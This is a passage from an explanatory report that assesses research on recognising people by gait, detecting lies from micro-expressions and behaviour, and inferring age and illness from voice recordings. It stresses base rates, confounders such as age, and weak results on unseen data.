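*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a newer version, tested with lists of about 880 people. The table shows how often the right person was among the first 20 results for the more difficult videos taken from far away or from a height. Guessing would score about 2%.

| What the system used | No usable face | Visible face |
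|---|---|---|
| Face | 42.9% | 80.0% |
| Body shape | 79.1% | 82.9% |
| Gait | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| All three | 91.0% | 95.5% |

When the face was unusable, gait alone did almost as well as all three together. Even when the face was visible, gait put the right person on the shortlist more often than the face did. The older version's gait component scored only 48.6% without a usable face. The improvement came with a switch to a large general-purpose vision model, which uses colour video instead of outlines. The gait results in the table may therefore partly reflect build or appearance, although the participants did change clothes.

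Gait was less effective at confirming a match. Liu and colleagues also set the system to reject weak matches, so that only 1% of searches for people who were not on the list produced a name. When the face was visible, gait alone then missed 75.9% of the people who were on the list, the face alone missed 57.1%, and the combination missed 44.9%. Gait seems most useful for narrowing down the candidates, and the face for choosing among them if the camera can see it. Every combined result includes gait, so the figures don't isolate its contribution.

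### When the person may not be on the list

Rank-1 accuracy assumes that everyone the camera sees is on the list. That may be realistic in an office where the list covers all the staff, but not at a station where the police are looking for a few people. *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), a study of face searches, notes that matching a stranger to someone on the list can lead to a wrongful arrest.

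The usual remedy is a threshold, so that the system returns a name only if the match is close enough. This creates two kinds of error, which *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) describes using terms from NIST, the US standards agency. In a false positive, the system matches someone who is not on the list to someone who is. In a miss, it fails to return a person who is on the list. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but increases misses.

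Without a usable face, the complete system in the BRIAR results put the right person among its first 20 matches 91.0% of the time, but with the threshold set for 1% false positives, it missed 69.3% of the people on the list.

Suppose 50,000 people walk into a stadium, ten of them are on a list of wanted people, and the system searches for each person once at these error rates:

- **False alarms:** 49,990 × 0.01, or about 500
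- **Wanted people found:** 10 × (1 − 0.693), or about 3
- **Share of alarms that are right:** 3 ÷ 503, or about 0.6%

Guards would stop more than 160 innocent people for each wanted person they found, and they would miss seven of the ten wanted people. If the camera could see every face, the system would find five or six of the ten, still with about 500 false alarms. FarSight missed only 32% in a 2025 NIST evaluation that used a different list, with one frontal photograph of each person. At that rate, it would find about seven of the ten, with the same number of false alarms.

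The problem is the base rate, because 49,990 people can cause a false alarm and only ten can cause a correct one. If the system finds three of the ten, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.006% for half the alarms to be right, and a threshold that strict would miss more of the ten. Checking each person again at each camera they pass would add more chances for error.

The same system is far more useful when other evidence has already narrowed the candidates. If investigators know that one of 20 employees walked down a corridor, the system can't mistake a stranger for one of them, and a ranked shortlist may help. The result still depends on the walker really being one of the 20.

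### Signs of illness and practical use

Doctors look at how patients walk because some illnesses affect it. Parkinson's disease, for example, often shortens steps and reduces arm swing, and frail people tend to walk slowly. Software that estimates joint positions can measure these changes, and Lin and colleagues list medical rehabilitation among the uses of gait recognition.

However, high scores for recognising people by their walk are not evidence that a system can diagnose illness accurately. The identity datasets label who is walking, so a system can score well on them without distinguishing a sick person from a healthy one. Short, slow steps may come from Parkinson's disease, a sore knee, fear of falling on ice or old age, so age is a likely confounder here too.

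Border and intelligence agencies have funded some of the research on identification. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence funded Liu and colleagues' work through IARPA. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, helped fund the collection by Komaty and colleagues, who modelled it on a border crossing where travellers register their faces by phone before they arrive. Yongzhen Huang, who worked on both Huang and colleagues' system and the collection by Hou and colleagues, is also affiliated with Watrix, a Beijing technology company. These links show official and commercial interest in the technology, but they don't show that it is in service.

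## Reading emotion and deceit from micro-expressions

A micro-expression is a facial movement lasting under about half a second, too short for most people to notice. Many psychologists and security trainers believe that people can't control these movements and that they can reveal a lie. This works only if someone detects the movement, the movement indicates a particular emotion, and that emotion indicates a lie. A program could classify brief facial movements almost perfectly and still be useless for catching liars if truthful people make the same movements just as often.

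### Therapy films and the idea of leakage

In 1966 Ernest Haggard and Kenneth Isaacs described fleeting expressions they had found while playing films of psychotherapy sessions in slow motion. They thought the expressions came from feelings the patients were repressing. Three years later, Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen made such expressions part of a theory of deception. According to *Emotional Intelligence and Mismatching Expressive and Verbal Messages*, they argued that people can fake an emotion, mask a real one with another expression, or keep a blank face. In each case, some of the real emotion may leak out.

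Supporters of the theory explain leakage by two routes from the brain to the face. *MMME* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes one that carries deliberate expressions and another that carries involuntary ones. On this view, a strong emotion starts to move the face before the person can stop it, and a micro-expression is the part of that movement that shows. Supporters expect micro-expressions mostly when people have a lot to lose, as in an interrogation. This makes the theory hard to test, because researchers can't expose volunteers to stakes as high as prison.

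There is some evidence that people can't fully control their faces. Burgoon (2018), in *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*, cites an experiment in which people lying about a mock crime could not fully suppress movements of their eyebrows and lip corners, even when told to. Burgoon criticizes the theory that micro-expressions reveal deceit, but she accepts this part of it.

### Detecting a movement that lasts a few frames

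Researchers have recorded thousands of brief facial movements, which last between 1/25 and 1/2 of a second according to Ma and colleagues. At 30 frames a second, a common rate for webcams, the longest fill 15 frames and the shortest only one. Many research cameras take 100 to 500 frames a second, so results from them may not carry over to an ordinary video call.

Even trained experts identify fewer than half of micro-expressions on average, according to a finding cited in *MEDN* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Practice seems to help. In a three-week pilot, people who used Ekman's commercial training tool got better at recognising micro-expressions, and those who did more sessions improved more (Wezowski and Penton-Voak, 2025, *An open label pilot study of micro expression recognition training*).

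Software can look for the muscle movements themselves, which Ekman and Friesen catalogued as "action units". Action unit 12, for example, pulls up the corners of the lips. Even for this more modest task, *AULLM++* (2026) describes a noticeable drop in performance on new datasets as typical of the field.

Most tests of emotion recognition also give the system a short clip that someone has already cut around the expression, and many systems need a person to mark the frame where the movement peaks. In a long recording, the software would have to find the expression first. Ma and colleagues judge that both finding and classifying micro-expressions from video remain "far below practical application needs". Talking makes this harder, and most lies are spoken. In one dataset built from a mock crime and interrogation, the ordinary movements of speech often hid the faint signals.

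### How software assigns an emotion

A typical system compares frames to estimate how far and in which direction each part of the face has moved. A neural network learns from labelled clips which patterns of movement go with which emotion.

To make the clips, researchers usually ask volunteers to keep a straight face while watching emotionally powerful videos. Coders then pick out the brief movements in the recordings and label each with an emotion. This method yields few micro-expressions. Ma and colleagues collected 634 from 75 people in 2,890 trials. The same recordings contained 2,841 longer expressions, so when volunteers failed to keep a straight face, an ordinary camera could usually have caught it.

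Lai, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Micro-Expression Recognition*, note that most older datasets hold fewer than 300 examples. The smallest in Ma and colleagues' list has 29, taken from poker games and television interviews. The largest, DFME, has 7,526 from 671 people.

The table gives the best scores that *STAG* (Sharma, Sharma and Singh, 2026) lists for three datasets. Each is an F1 score averaged over the emotions, on a scale from 0 to 1. An emotion scores well only if the system finds most examples of it and rarely applies the label wrongly.

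| Dataset | People | Micro-expressions | Categories | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASME II | 26 | about 250 | 3 | 0.99 |
| CASME II | 26 | about 250 | 5 | 0.87 |
| SAMM | 32 | 159 | 3 | 0.92 |
| SAMM | 32 | 159 | 5 | 0.88 |
| DFME | 671 | 7,526 | 7 | 0.51 |

The three-category tests only require a system to classify an expression as positive, negative or surprised. The 0.92 for SAMM is Sharma and colleagues' own result. They appear not to have kept each person's clips together when splitting the data for training and testing, so the system may have trained on other clips of the faces it was tested on.

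DFME is a better test of how well these systems tell emotions apart, because it has far more people and more categories. In a separate seven-emotion test on DFME, Sharma and colleagues' system scored 0.80 for surprise and 0.76 for happiness, but 0.30 for fear and 0.24 for anger. A lie-catcher would most want to recognise fear, since a liar may be afraid of being caught.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

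Sharma and colleagues also trained their system on one dataset and tested it on others, using the three broad categories.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| NaME | SAMM | 0.91 |
| DFME | CASME II | 0.85 |
| CASME II | SAMM | 0.60 |
| 4DME | SAMM | 0.49 |
| DFME | SMIC-HS | 0.35 |
| NaME | SMIC-HS | 0.21 |

The system can therefore work on new recordings, but how well it does depends heavily on which datasets are used for training and testing. The difficulty of the SMIC-HS clips does not fully explain the low scores on them, because the same system reached 0.74 after training on that dataset. Sharma and colleagues blame differences in recording conditions, participants and labelling. A version trained on SAMM to distinguish five emotions scored only 0.22 on CASME II.

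*Micro-Expression Recognition via Fine-Grained Dynamic Perception* (Shao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop. Its system was 88% accurate on CASME II and 87% on SAMM with five categories. When trained on one dataset and tested on the other, it was 58% accurate on SAMM and 62% on CASME II, even with only three categories (happiness, surprise and "others").

The system's 62% accuracy is about what a program would score by always answering "others", since Shao and colleagues count 99 clips of "others" in CASME II, 32 of happiness and 28 of surprise. The system had learned something, because its average accuracy across the three categories was 56%, compared with 33% for guessing, but it was still far from being able to read a stranger's hidden feelings.

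### From a movement to a feeling

A perfect score would only mean that the software agreed with the coders. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recognising a displayed expression from inferring what the person feels, which nobody can observe directly. Most of the results above concern displayed expressions, although many of the papers introduce their work as a way to reveal hidden emotions.

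The labels show that facial movements are only loosely connected to emotion. Hu and colleagues found clips with exactly the same action units but different emotion labels, sometimes from the same person. They suggest that the sequence of movements contains further clues to the emotion, and built a network to look for them. Alternatively, the coders may have relied on something outside the face, such as the film the volunteer was watching, which software that receives only the face could not recover.

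The same problem affects ordinary expressions. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for six common emotions and found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But the expressions vary a great deal between cultures and situations, and even between people in the same situation. People also scowl when they aren't angry, such as when they are concentrating.

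By Bayes' rule, the chance that a scowling person is angry depends on how often angry people scowl, how common anger is in that situation, and how often people scowl for other reasons. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, 2023) gives the example of a friend who scowls when asked about the weather. The weather may be awful, the question may be silly, or the friend may still be upset about yesterday's argument.

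Burgoon describes a small experiment that measured the mismatch between reported emotions and facial expressions. Researchers showed people the scene from *The Shining* in which Jack Nicholson attacks a bathroom door with an axe. The textbook expression for the reported emotion appeared on the faces of one of the 14 viewers who reported only disgust, none of the 11 who reported surprise, and both of those who reported fear.

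Defenders of basic emotions, the view that a few emotions have their own universal expressions, can explain such results with "display rules". Ekman and Friesen argued that every culture has these rules about which feelings people may show and when. A person who feels disgust but doesn't show it may be following such a rule, so the mismatch doesn't prove that disgust has no natural expression.

In 2019, Alan Cowen and colleagues, who also think expressions carry reliable information, replied to Barrett's review that the debate had focused on too few emotions. They argued that people distinguish dozens of emotions from the face, body and voice together. In a 2021 study of millions of online videos, Cowen and other colleagues found that certain expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world.

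These replies reasonably support the idea that expressions carry information, but they give much less support to reading micro-expressions. If people routinely hide and fake expressions, as display rules imply, it is harder for an observer to infer feelings from faces. The video study linked visible expressions to situations such as weddings and sport, but it did not show that a half-second twitch reveals what someone privately feels.

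### How often liars show micro-expressions

Even if every micro-expression showed a genuine emotion, that wouldn't prove someone was lying, because innocent people have emotions too. Ekman called this problem the Othello error. In Shakespeare's play, Othello takes Desdemona's distress as proof of her guilt, when she is afraid that he won't believe her. Liars may feel relief, pleasure at getting away with it, or little emotion if the stakes are low.

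Micro-expressions are also rare. In 2008 Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke showed people images meant to provoke emotions such as disgust, sadness and fear, and asked them to respond with either a genuine or a false expression. Burgoon reports that only 2% of about 700 expressions were micro-expressions. Porter and ten Brinke later studied public appeals for the return of missing relatives, some made by people who were lying. They found six micro-expressions among the liars and eight among the truthful. Someone looking for micro-expressions would therefore miss most liars and have no good reason to suspect the people who showed one.

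Longer expressions, lasting about a second or more, were more useful. In these, the liars in those appeals showed more signs of happiness and less convincing grief. This is some evidence that emotions leak when the stakes are high, but it doesn't support looking for micro-expressions in particular.

The best evidence on the other side is *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent* (Matsumoto and Hwang, 2018), which used recorded interviews modelled on a security checkpoint. Expressions lasting up to 0.4 or 0.5 seconds distinguished liars from truth-tellers, but those lasting up to 0.3 seconds did not. Nor did expressions that met the strictest definition, 0.04 to 0.2 seconds, which were very rare. The most accurate cutoff was one second, which includes many ordinary expressions. The result therefore depends on how long an expression can last and still count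 as a micro-expression, and it comes from one kind of lie in one setting.

Burgoon thinks stiffness in liars under pressure is a better clue than micro-expressions. In one experiment she cites, guilty participants varied their expressions of disgust, fear, sadness and surprise much less than innocent ones when answering the key questions in an interview test. Much of the evidence comes from Burgoon and her collaborators, and she acknowledges that the cause of the stiffness is unclear. She also notes that fear and anxiety can make people keep still, so truthful people who are nervous could be mistaken for liars.

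Decades of research have not found a reliable sign of lying in how people look or move. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) cites an analysis of 116 studies which concluded that "the looks and sounds of deceit are faint", and finds that this still holds. But *The establishment of dynamic microexpression training tool* (2026) still introduces micro-expressions as an effective way to detect lies.

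Courses on reading micro-expressions teach people to look for leaked emotions. *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training* describes a course that covers fear of getting caught, shame about lying and delight in fooling someone, followed by practice on brief expressions. *Training Emotion Recognition Accuracy* notes that few peer-reviewed studies have examined Ekman's training tool, despite its wide commercial use.

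In 2019 Jordan and colleagues tested whether training people to spot micro-expressions helps them catch liars. They gave some participants the training and others sham training or none, then showed them videos of real people lying or telling the truth when the stakes were high. The trained group did no better than the others. People can therefore get better at spotting micro-expressions without getting better at spotting lies, as we would expect if liars and truth-tellers show them about equally often.

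### Software that judges truthfulness

Automated lie detectors can work without micro-expressions by learning from examples which combinations of facial expression, gesture, gaze and tone of voice go with lying. People are a poor standard of comparison because their average accuracy at detecting lies is only about 54%, according to a 2006 analysis by Bond and DePaulo.

*DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a multimodal model on videos of people lying and telling the truth, then tests it on recordings from the same collection and from a collection not used in training. The paper also tests GPT-4o, an older general-purpose OpenAI model, on the video alone and without special training.

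| Collection | Type of lie | DecepGPT, familiar collection | DecepGPT, unseen collection | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOLOS | Stories on a game show | 73.2% | 63.5% | 66.4% |
| Bag-of-Lies | Descriptions of pictures | 63.5% | 59.6% | 57.1% |
| MU3D | Opinions of other people | 61.3% | 57.2% | 54.1% |

About half the clips in each collection are lies, so guessing would score around 50%. DecepGPT scores higher than that on every collection, but it is wrong about two times in five on a collection it hasn't seen. *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports a result close to this. It compares many combinations of features and training methods, the best of which averaged 59.7% on unseen collections. Newer models could score higher than GPT-4o.

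Huang and colleagues also built a collection from versions of the television show *To Tell the Truth* in the United States, Germany, Vietnam and Bulgaria. DecepGPT averaged 62.6% when trained and tested on the same country's show, and 57.7% across countries. But in this game two of every three contestants are lying. If the tests kept that proportion, a program that called everyone a liar would be right 66.7% of the time, better than DecepGPT did in any of the four countries.

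*SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives similar reason for caution. It reports on a contest to build lie detectors that would work in new settings, in which 18 teams submitted results. The winner scored 71.4%, and the next two scored 57.6% and 57.2%. The runners-up had F1 scores of only 0.08 and 0.11, so they had probably given almost everyone the same answer. The winning system turned measurements of the face into written descriptions and had a large language model interpret them. Its score is the most promising of these results, but it is the best of 18 entries in one contest, so the system could well score lower on another test.

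The training data is a further weakness. Most of it comes from games and laboratory tasks, where liars have little at stake. One widely used collection has 121 clips from real trials, but its labels come from the case outcomes, so software trained on it will treat any wrong outcome as correct.

### Behaviour detection at airports

The largest practical trial of these ideas took place at American airports. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) trained officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception, and to refer suspicious ones for further screening. The training included micro-expressions, but officers also looked for many other kinds of behaviour, so the programme tested behaviour detection in general more than micro-expressions alone.

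The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the TSA's programme several times. In 2010 it found that the TSA had introduced the programme nationwide before establishing that it had a scientific basis. A 2011 government study reported that the officers did better than random selection, but the GAO found flaws in how the study was designed and carried out.

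By 2013 the programme had cost about $900 million. The GAO looked at reviews covering more than 400 studies and concluded that people identify deception from behaviour at chance or slightly better. It recommended that the TSA limit future funding. The TSA later shortened its list of suspicious behaviours to 36, and in 2017 the GAO found that the agency had no valid evidence for 28 of them.

Burgoon cites GAO figures showing that only 0.6% of about 61,000 referrals in 2011 and 2012 led to an arrest, or roughly one arrest for every 170 referrals. The arrest rate isn't enough to tell whether the method worked, because officers can arrest people for reasons unrelated to terrorism, such as an outstanding warrant, and a fair test would also need the arrest rate among passengers chosen at random.

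Even a method that beats chance would flag mostly innocent people if few of those screened were hiding anything serious. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 passengers are, and a method classifies both groups correctly 60% of the time, about as well as the best software does on datasets it was not trained on. It would flag 60 of the 100, along with 39,960 innocent passengers, so about one flag in 670 would be right.

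## Inferring age and illness from the voice

Many illnesses change how people sound. Speaking takes air from the lungs, vocal folds that vibrate evenly, muscles that move the tongue and lips on time, and a brain that can find the next word. Trouble with any of these may be audible. Software trained on recordings of patients and healthy volunteers often scores well at telling them apart. It is much harder to show that the software has detected the illness rather than something that tends to accompany it, such as old age.

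Loose vocabulary makes the claims harder to judge. In July 2026, 24 experts from Europe and North America announced agreed definitions that separate vocal measures from validated vocal biomarkers. Under these definitions, the length of a speaker's pauses is a vocal measure, and it becomes a vocal biomarker only once researchers have validated it as a sign of a health condition. The announcement, the Luxembourg Institute of Health's *Predicting disease through voice recordings and AI* (2026), uses the term more loosely. It calls voice-derived clues to Parkinson's disease, depression and diabetes "vocal biomarkers" and predicts that doctors will use them soon. The experts hope their definitions will support future guidance from regulators.

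### How illness changes speech

When a person speaks, air from the lungs makes the vocal folds in the throat vibrate, and the mouth, throat and nose shape the resulting buzz into vowels and consonants.

Heart failure can affect both breathing and the vibration of the vocal folds. When the heart pumps too weakly, fluid collects in the lungs and other tissues. Fuller, Okwose and colleagues (2026), in *Voice recognition as an innovative method to identify and monitor heart failure*, explain that breathless people pause more and speak more slowly, and that swelling may press on a nerve that serves the larynx. Patients usually weigh themselves every day to check for fluid, but their weight rises only after a lot has built up. Some studies have found changes in the voice after much smaller amounts, so the voice could give an earlier warning. Fuller and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms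 are not fully understood. Most patients are also old enough to have thinner, stiffer vocal folds even without heart failure.

Parkinson's disease slows and stiffens movement, including the small movements of speech, so the voice tends to become quieter and flatter, and consonants less crisp. *Voice-Based Detection of Parkinson's Disease Using Machine and Deep Learning Approaches* (Sedigh Malekroodi, Lee and Yi, 2025) reports that 70% to 90% of patients have voice disorders, which sometimes appear up to five years before the problems with movement. Two common measures of the voice are jitter, the variation in length from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, and shimmer, the variation in their strength. Both also increase with age in healthy people.

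*Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviewed 68 studies, 56 of them on depression. People with depression generally spoke more slowly and quietly, paused for longer, varied their pitch less and said less overall, although the studies did not all agree.

Dementia can change what a person says while leaving their voice clear. They may search for a word, replace it with "thing", or lose track of a story halfway through.

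### What the sound reveals and what the words reveal

Much of the research on Parkinson's disease uses recordings of people saying "aah" for as long as they can. These recordings contain no words, so any sign of illness in them must come from the breath and the vocal folds, and a transcript would miss it. For dementia, researchers more often ask people to describe a picture or retell a story, because these tasks test memory and vocabulary.

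Mental health researchers have studied the sound of speech far more than its words. Of the studies that Uy and colleagues reviewed, 47 measured pitch and 38 measured loudness, but only 9 looked at word choice or pronouns and 8 at the emotional tone of the language. People with depression tended to talk more about themselves and use fewer positive words. In one of the studies, a model based on language did better than a model based on sound alone.

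Pauses belong to both categories. A speaker may pause to breathe, to search for a word, or because their thinking has slowed, and the silence sounds much the same in each case. A transcript that marks when each word began preserves the pauses even though it discards the voice.

Illness also accounts for only a small part of the differences between voices. In another study in the review, the main differences in a model's numerical description of voices reflected the speakers' sex and identity, not depression. The model was only slightly more accurate than a simple baseline on an ordinary group of patients. It did much better only when the researchers limited the test to people with very high or very low scores on a distress questionnaire, which left out all the difficult cases.

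### Estimating age

Software can estimate a stranger's age after learning from recordings of people whose ages are known. *Quantifying healthy aging in older veterans* tested this on archived interviews with American men who served in the Second World War. The estimates were off by 3.3 years on average and fell within five years of the true age 78.5% of the time.

The men's average age was 86, and their ages probably didn't vary much because they had all served in the same war. A program that guessed 86 for everyone might have done nearly as well, so the result is a poor guide to how accurately software could estimate the age of an unknown adult.

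The interviews have the advantage that nobody recorded them to estimate age, so they resemble what a passive recorder would pick up. *VoxKnesset* (Marmor, Zulti and colleagues, 2026) has the same advantage and contains 2,300 hours of speech from 393 speakers in Israel's parliament. Its recordings of a single speaker span up to 15 years, so researchers can study how one person's voice changes with age as well as how older and younger speakers differ.

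An error in the estimate may also be informative. *Speech clocks decode dementia phenotypes, social exposome, and biological aging*, published in September 2026, covers 2,928 Spanish speakers from five Latin American countries, about half of them with dementia or a milder cognitive impairment. The researchers estimated each person's age from both sound and words, then calculated:

speech age gap = estimated age − true age

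Live Science's *Your voice may reveal how fast you're aging* reports that people whose speech sounded older than they were were more likely to have cognitive problems, dementia and signs of faster biological ageing. For example, a 70-year-old whose speech resembles that of a typical 76-year-old has a gap of +6 years between speech age and actual age.

Subtracting the true age is sensible because it makes it harder for a model to pick out patients by old age alone. It may not be enough, since such software tends to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's. People with older-sounding speech also tended to have worse social and economic circumstances. The measure includes vocabulary, and someone who left school early may use plainer words throughout life, so a large gap could partly reflect schooling. The method also needs testing in other languages and on the same people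 over time.

### The Bridge2AI audit

The Bridge2AI Voice Dataset contains recordings of 833 people, made for health research at five clinical sites in the United States and Canada. Purkayastha (2026) used it in *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* to test how far age could explain a good score.

Purkayastha trained a large neural network to distinguish the voices of people with Parkinson's disease from those of a comparison group. The 106 people with Parkinson's had an average age of 72, and the 147 volunteers in the comparison group had an average age of 45. The network used charts of the pitches in recordings of eight speaking tasks, which included holding a vowel, reading a passage and retelling a story. Tested on people who were not in its training data, it had an AUC of 0.843, while recent studies had reported 0.85 to 0.97.

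A second, simple model used only each person's age. Its AUC was 0.875, which means that in about seven out of eight random pairs of a patient and a volunteer, the patient was older. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance, so the speech model's whole score could have come from recognising old voices.

To find out whether it had learned anything else, Purkayastha compared the models on narrower groups of people.

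| People compared | Number | Speech model's AUC | AUC of age alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 252 | 0.843 | 0.875 |
| Aged 55 to 85 | 151 | 0.805 | 0.655 |
| Aged 60 to 80 | 129 | 0.787 | 0.568 |
| Aged 60 to 80, with a new model trained only on them | 129 | 0.798 | 0.555 |
| Aged 60 to 80, United States only | 84 | 0.726 | – |
| Aged 60 to 80, United States only, in pairs of similar age and sex | 56 | 0.760 | 0.504 |

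Among people aged 60 to 80, the patients were on average only 1.4 years older than the volunteers, so age was almost useless for telling them apart. The speech model still scored 0.787, but it had trained on the whole group, where old voices nearly always belonged to patients, and this could have influenced its answers. A new model that had almost no age difference to learn from scored about the same, which is good evidence that age does not explain the scores.

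Country was another confounder. All 62 Canadians in the comparison had Parkinson's disease, so anything peculiar to the Canadian recordings, such as an accent, a microphone or the echo of a room, would have identified patients. Without the Canadians, the score fell to 0.726, which Purkayastha considers the least confounded estimate. The last row also balances age and sex more closely, but it has only 28 pairs of people. Its margin of error, 0.63 to 0.88, includes 0.726, so the two results are compatible.

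The audit therefore supports a real but weaker signal of Parkinson's disease in the voice. The speech model beat age by more than chance would explain in every narrower comparison for which the table gives both scores. Age alone could have produced all of the first score, 0.843. The drop of 0.056, to 0.787, doesn't measure how much age contributed, because AUCs can't be divided into parts that add up.

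Even 0.726 may be slightly too high. Purkayastha stopped training each model when it did best on the same people later used to test it, which favours the speech model. The American sites may also have differed in their rooms and equipment, and the analysis did not account for the patients' medication.

When Purkayastha used every available speaking task instead of eight, the AUC rose to 0.942, but the increase may have been unrelated to Parkinson's disease. Participants had not all completed the same tasks, so the model may have identified some patients from the pattern of missing recordings.

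The model then scored only 0.618 on an earlier release of the dataset, which covered many of the same people but whose recordings had been processed differently. Purkayastha attributes the low score to the processing. The test may also have been harder. It included 381 people without Parkinson's disease, but the whole dataset has only 148 volunteers in its healthy comparison group, so more than 200 of the 381 must have come from outside that group, and many probably had other illnesses. Parkinson's disease is harder to distinguish from other illnesses, as doctors have to do, than from good health.

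The results for dementia followed much the same pattern. The speech model scored 0.895 and age alone scored 0.905. Among people aged 60 to 80, the speech model scored 0.809 and age alone scored 0.598. But again all the Canadians were patients, and only two Americans in that age range had dementia, so the effects of disease and country can't be separated. The dementia result also doesn't independently confirm the finding about age, because both comparisons used the same young volunteers.

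Purkayastha also looked at 13 published studies of Parkinson's disease and the voice. Only seven gave the ages of both patients and volunteers, and none compared its model with one that used only age and sex. The check is not difficult, since participants with no experience in this field noticed the age problem in the Bridge2AI data within hours at a summer school in 2025.

COPD, a chronic lung disease, is more common in old age, so a model that screens for it by voice may rely on age. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026) points out that a flexible model may work out age from the voice, so withholding people's ages from the model does not solve this problem.

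Small and unbalanced datasets can also produce misleading scores. Sedigh Malekroodi and colleagues found that 15 of the 69 studies they reviewed used a Turkish dataset of 188 people with Parkinson's disease and 64 without. A program that diagnosed everyone in it with the disease would be right 75% of the time. Another popular dataset has 195 recordings from only 31 people. Splitting those recordings at random can put the same person's voice in both the training and test data.

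### COVID-19 and symptoms people could report themselves

Research on COVID-19 had already shown how a confounder can raise scores across a field. By July 2022, 93 published papers had reported evidence that software could detect the infection from speech, coughs or breathing, and 44 of them reported scores above 0.90. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale for the British government in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2023). They collected recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory test results, of whom 23,514 had tested positive. Their best model had an AUC of 0.846 on recordings of people reading a sentence aloud.

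Many of the volunteers came from the national testing service, where most people took a test because they had symptoms, so infection and symptoms were much more strongly correlated in the study than in the general population. A model could score well by detecting whether someone sounded ill, whatever the cause.

Coppock and colleagues then built a test in which each combination of age, gender and symptoms had equal numbers of infected and uninfected people. Coughs were now equally common in both groups, so hearing one no longer helped identify infection. The AUC fell to 0.619. The researchers suspect that part of the remaining signal came from unmeasured factors, such as the recording environment or unreported symptoms.

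Matching people by symptoms is different from matching them by age. Parkinson's disease doesn't make anyone older, but COVID-19 does cause coughs, so matching by symptoms also removed some of the real effect of the disease. Coppock and colleagues did this deliberately, because they wanted to know whether the recording added anything to what people can report on a questionnaire, such as a cough.

In a test group designed to resemble the general population, adding audio to a model that used symptoms and basic personal details raised its score from 0.757 to 0.787, a small gain for a health service that can ask people how they feel. The audio model alone scored 0.733, which is the more relevant figure for passive recording because an eavesdropper can't ask. Much of that score probably comes from audible signs that the speaker is unwell, which a human listener might also notice.

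### Diabetes and false alarms

Type 2 diabetes is less obvious to the ear, though earlier studies had linked it to a hoarser, rougher voice and weaker control of breathing. In September 2026, the company Klick Labs published a study of 461 adults who had recorded 14,759 short sentences on their own phones. The results appear in Хусаинов, in *Учёные научились выявлять признаки диабета 2-го типа по голосу*, a report on a Russian medical news site. The model had a balanced accuracy of 71.3% for women and 72.4% for men. Balanced accuracy is an average of two rates:

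balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) ÷ 2

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

The company had reported higher figures in 2023. According to CLP Magazine's *Using AI and a Person's Voice to Screen for Diabetes*, a model tested on 267 people had an accuracy of 89% for women and 86% for men. But that model also received each person's age, sex, height and weight. Older and heavier people are more likely to have type 2 diabetes, so these details could have been quite informative on their own. The new model received only the sound, with separate versions for women and men. Its lower score is consistent with the earlier model having relied partly on the other details, although the two studies also used different participants, sentences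 and measures of accuracy. The new model may still infer something about age or build from the voice.

A balanced accuracy of 72% is clearly better than guessing, but most positive results would still be wrong in an ordinary population. Suppose the sensitivity and specificity are both 72%, and 100 people in a group of 1,000 have diabetes:

- **People with diabetes:** the test flags 72 of the 100.
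- **People without diabetes:** the test wrongly flags 252 of the 900.
- **Share of positive results that are right:** 72 ÷ 324, or about 22%.

Of the 676 people who test negative, 28 (about 4%) have diabetes. The recording therefore changes the probability that someone has diabetes from 10% to 22% if the test is positive, or to 4% if it is negative. That might help a clinic decide whom to invite first for a blood test, but a voicemail would be a poor basis for concluding that somebody is diabetic.

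The second study that month was much larger. The Chinese news report *AI凭20秒语音高概率筛查出2型糖尿病* (刘, 2026) describes a model that researchers at RMIT University in Melbourne and elsewhere trained on the voices of 21,129 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read one of Aesop's fables aloud, and the model used 20 seconds of the recording. In a test on 801 people, it flagged 82% of those with diabetes, but also 47% of those without it. If 10% of the people screened had diabetes, it would flag about half of everybody, and about 16% of the people it flagged would have the disease. The researchers say it can't replace a blood test.

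Screening is meant to find people who don't know they are ill, and the figures are worse for them. 刘 reports that about 30% of type 2 diabetes cases in Britain are undiagnosed. If 100 of 1,000 people have diabetes and 70 of them already know, the remaining 930 people include only 30 cases. If those 930 took a test with 72% sensitivity and specificity, about 8% of the positive results would be correct. The test might also miss more of these cases, because people with undiagnosed diabetes may have had it for less time, with less effect on the voice.

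Parkinson's disease is rarer still, affecting about 1% of people over 60. In Purkayastha's full group, the speech model found 68% of the patients and wrongly flagged 22% of the volunteers. At those rates, about 3% of the people over 60 it flagged would have the disease, and probably fewer, because age had helped the model tell patients from volunteers in that test.

### From set tasks to overheard conversation

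Nearly all this evidence comes from people who knew they were being recorded and spoke as instructed. In the mental-health review, 54 of the 68 studies (79%) used set tasks, such as reading a passage or answering fixed questions. Sixteen used more natural speech, such as interviews, and three collected speech passively during daily life. Some studies used more than one kind of speech.

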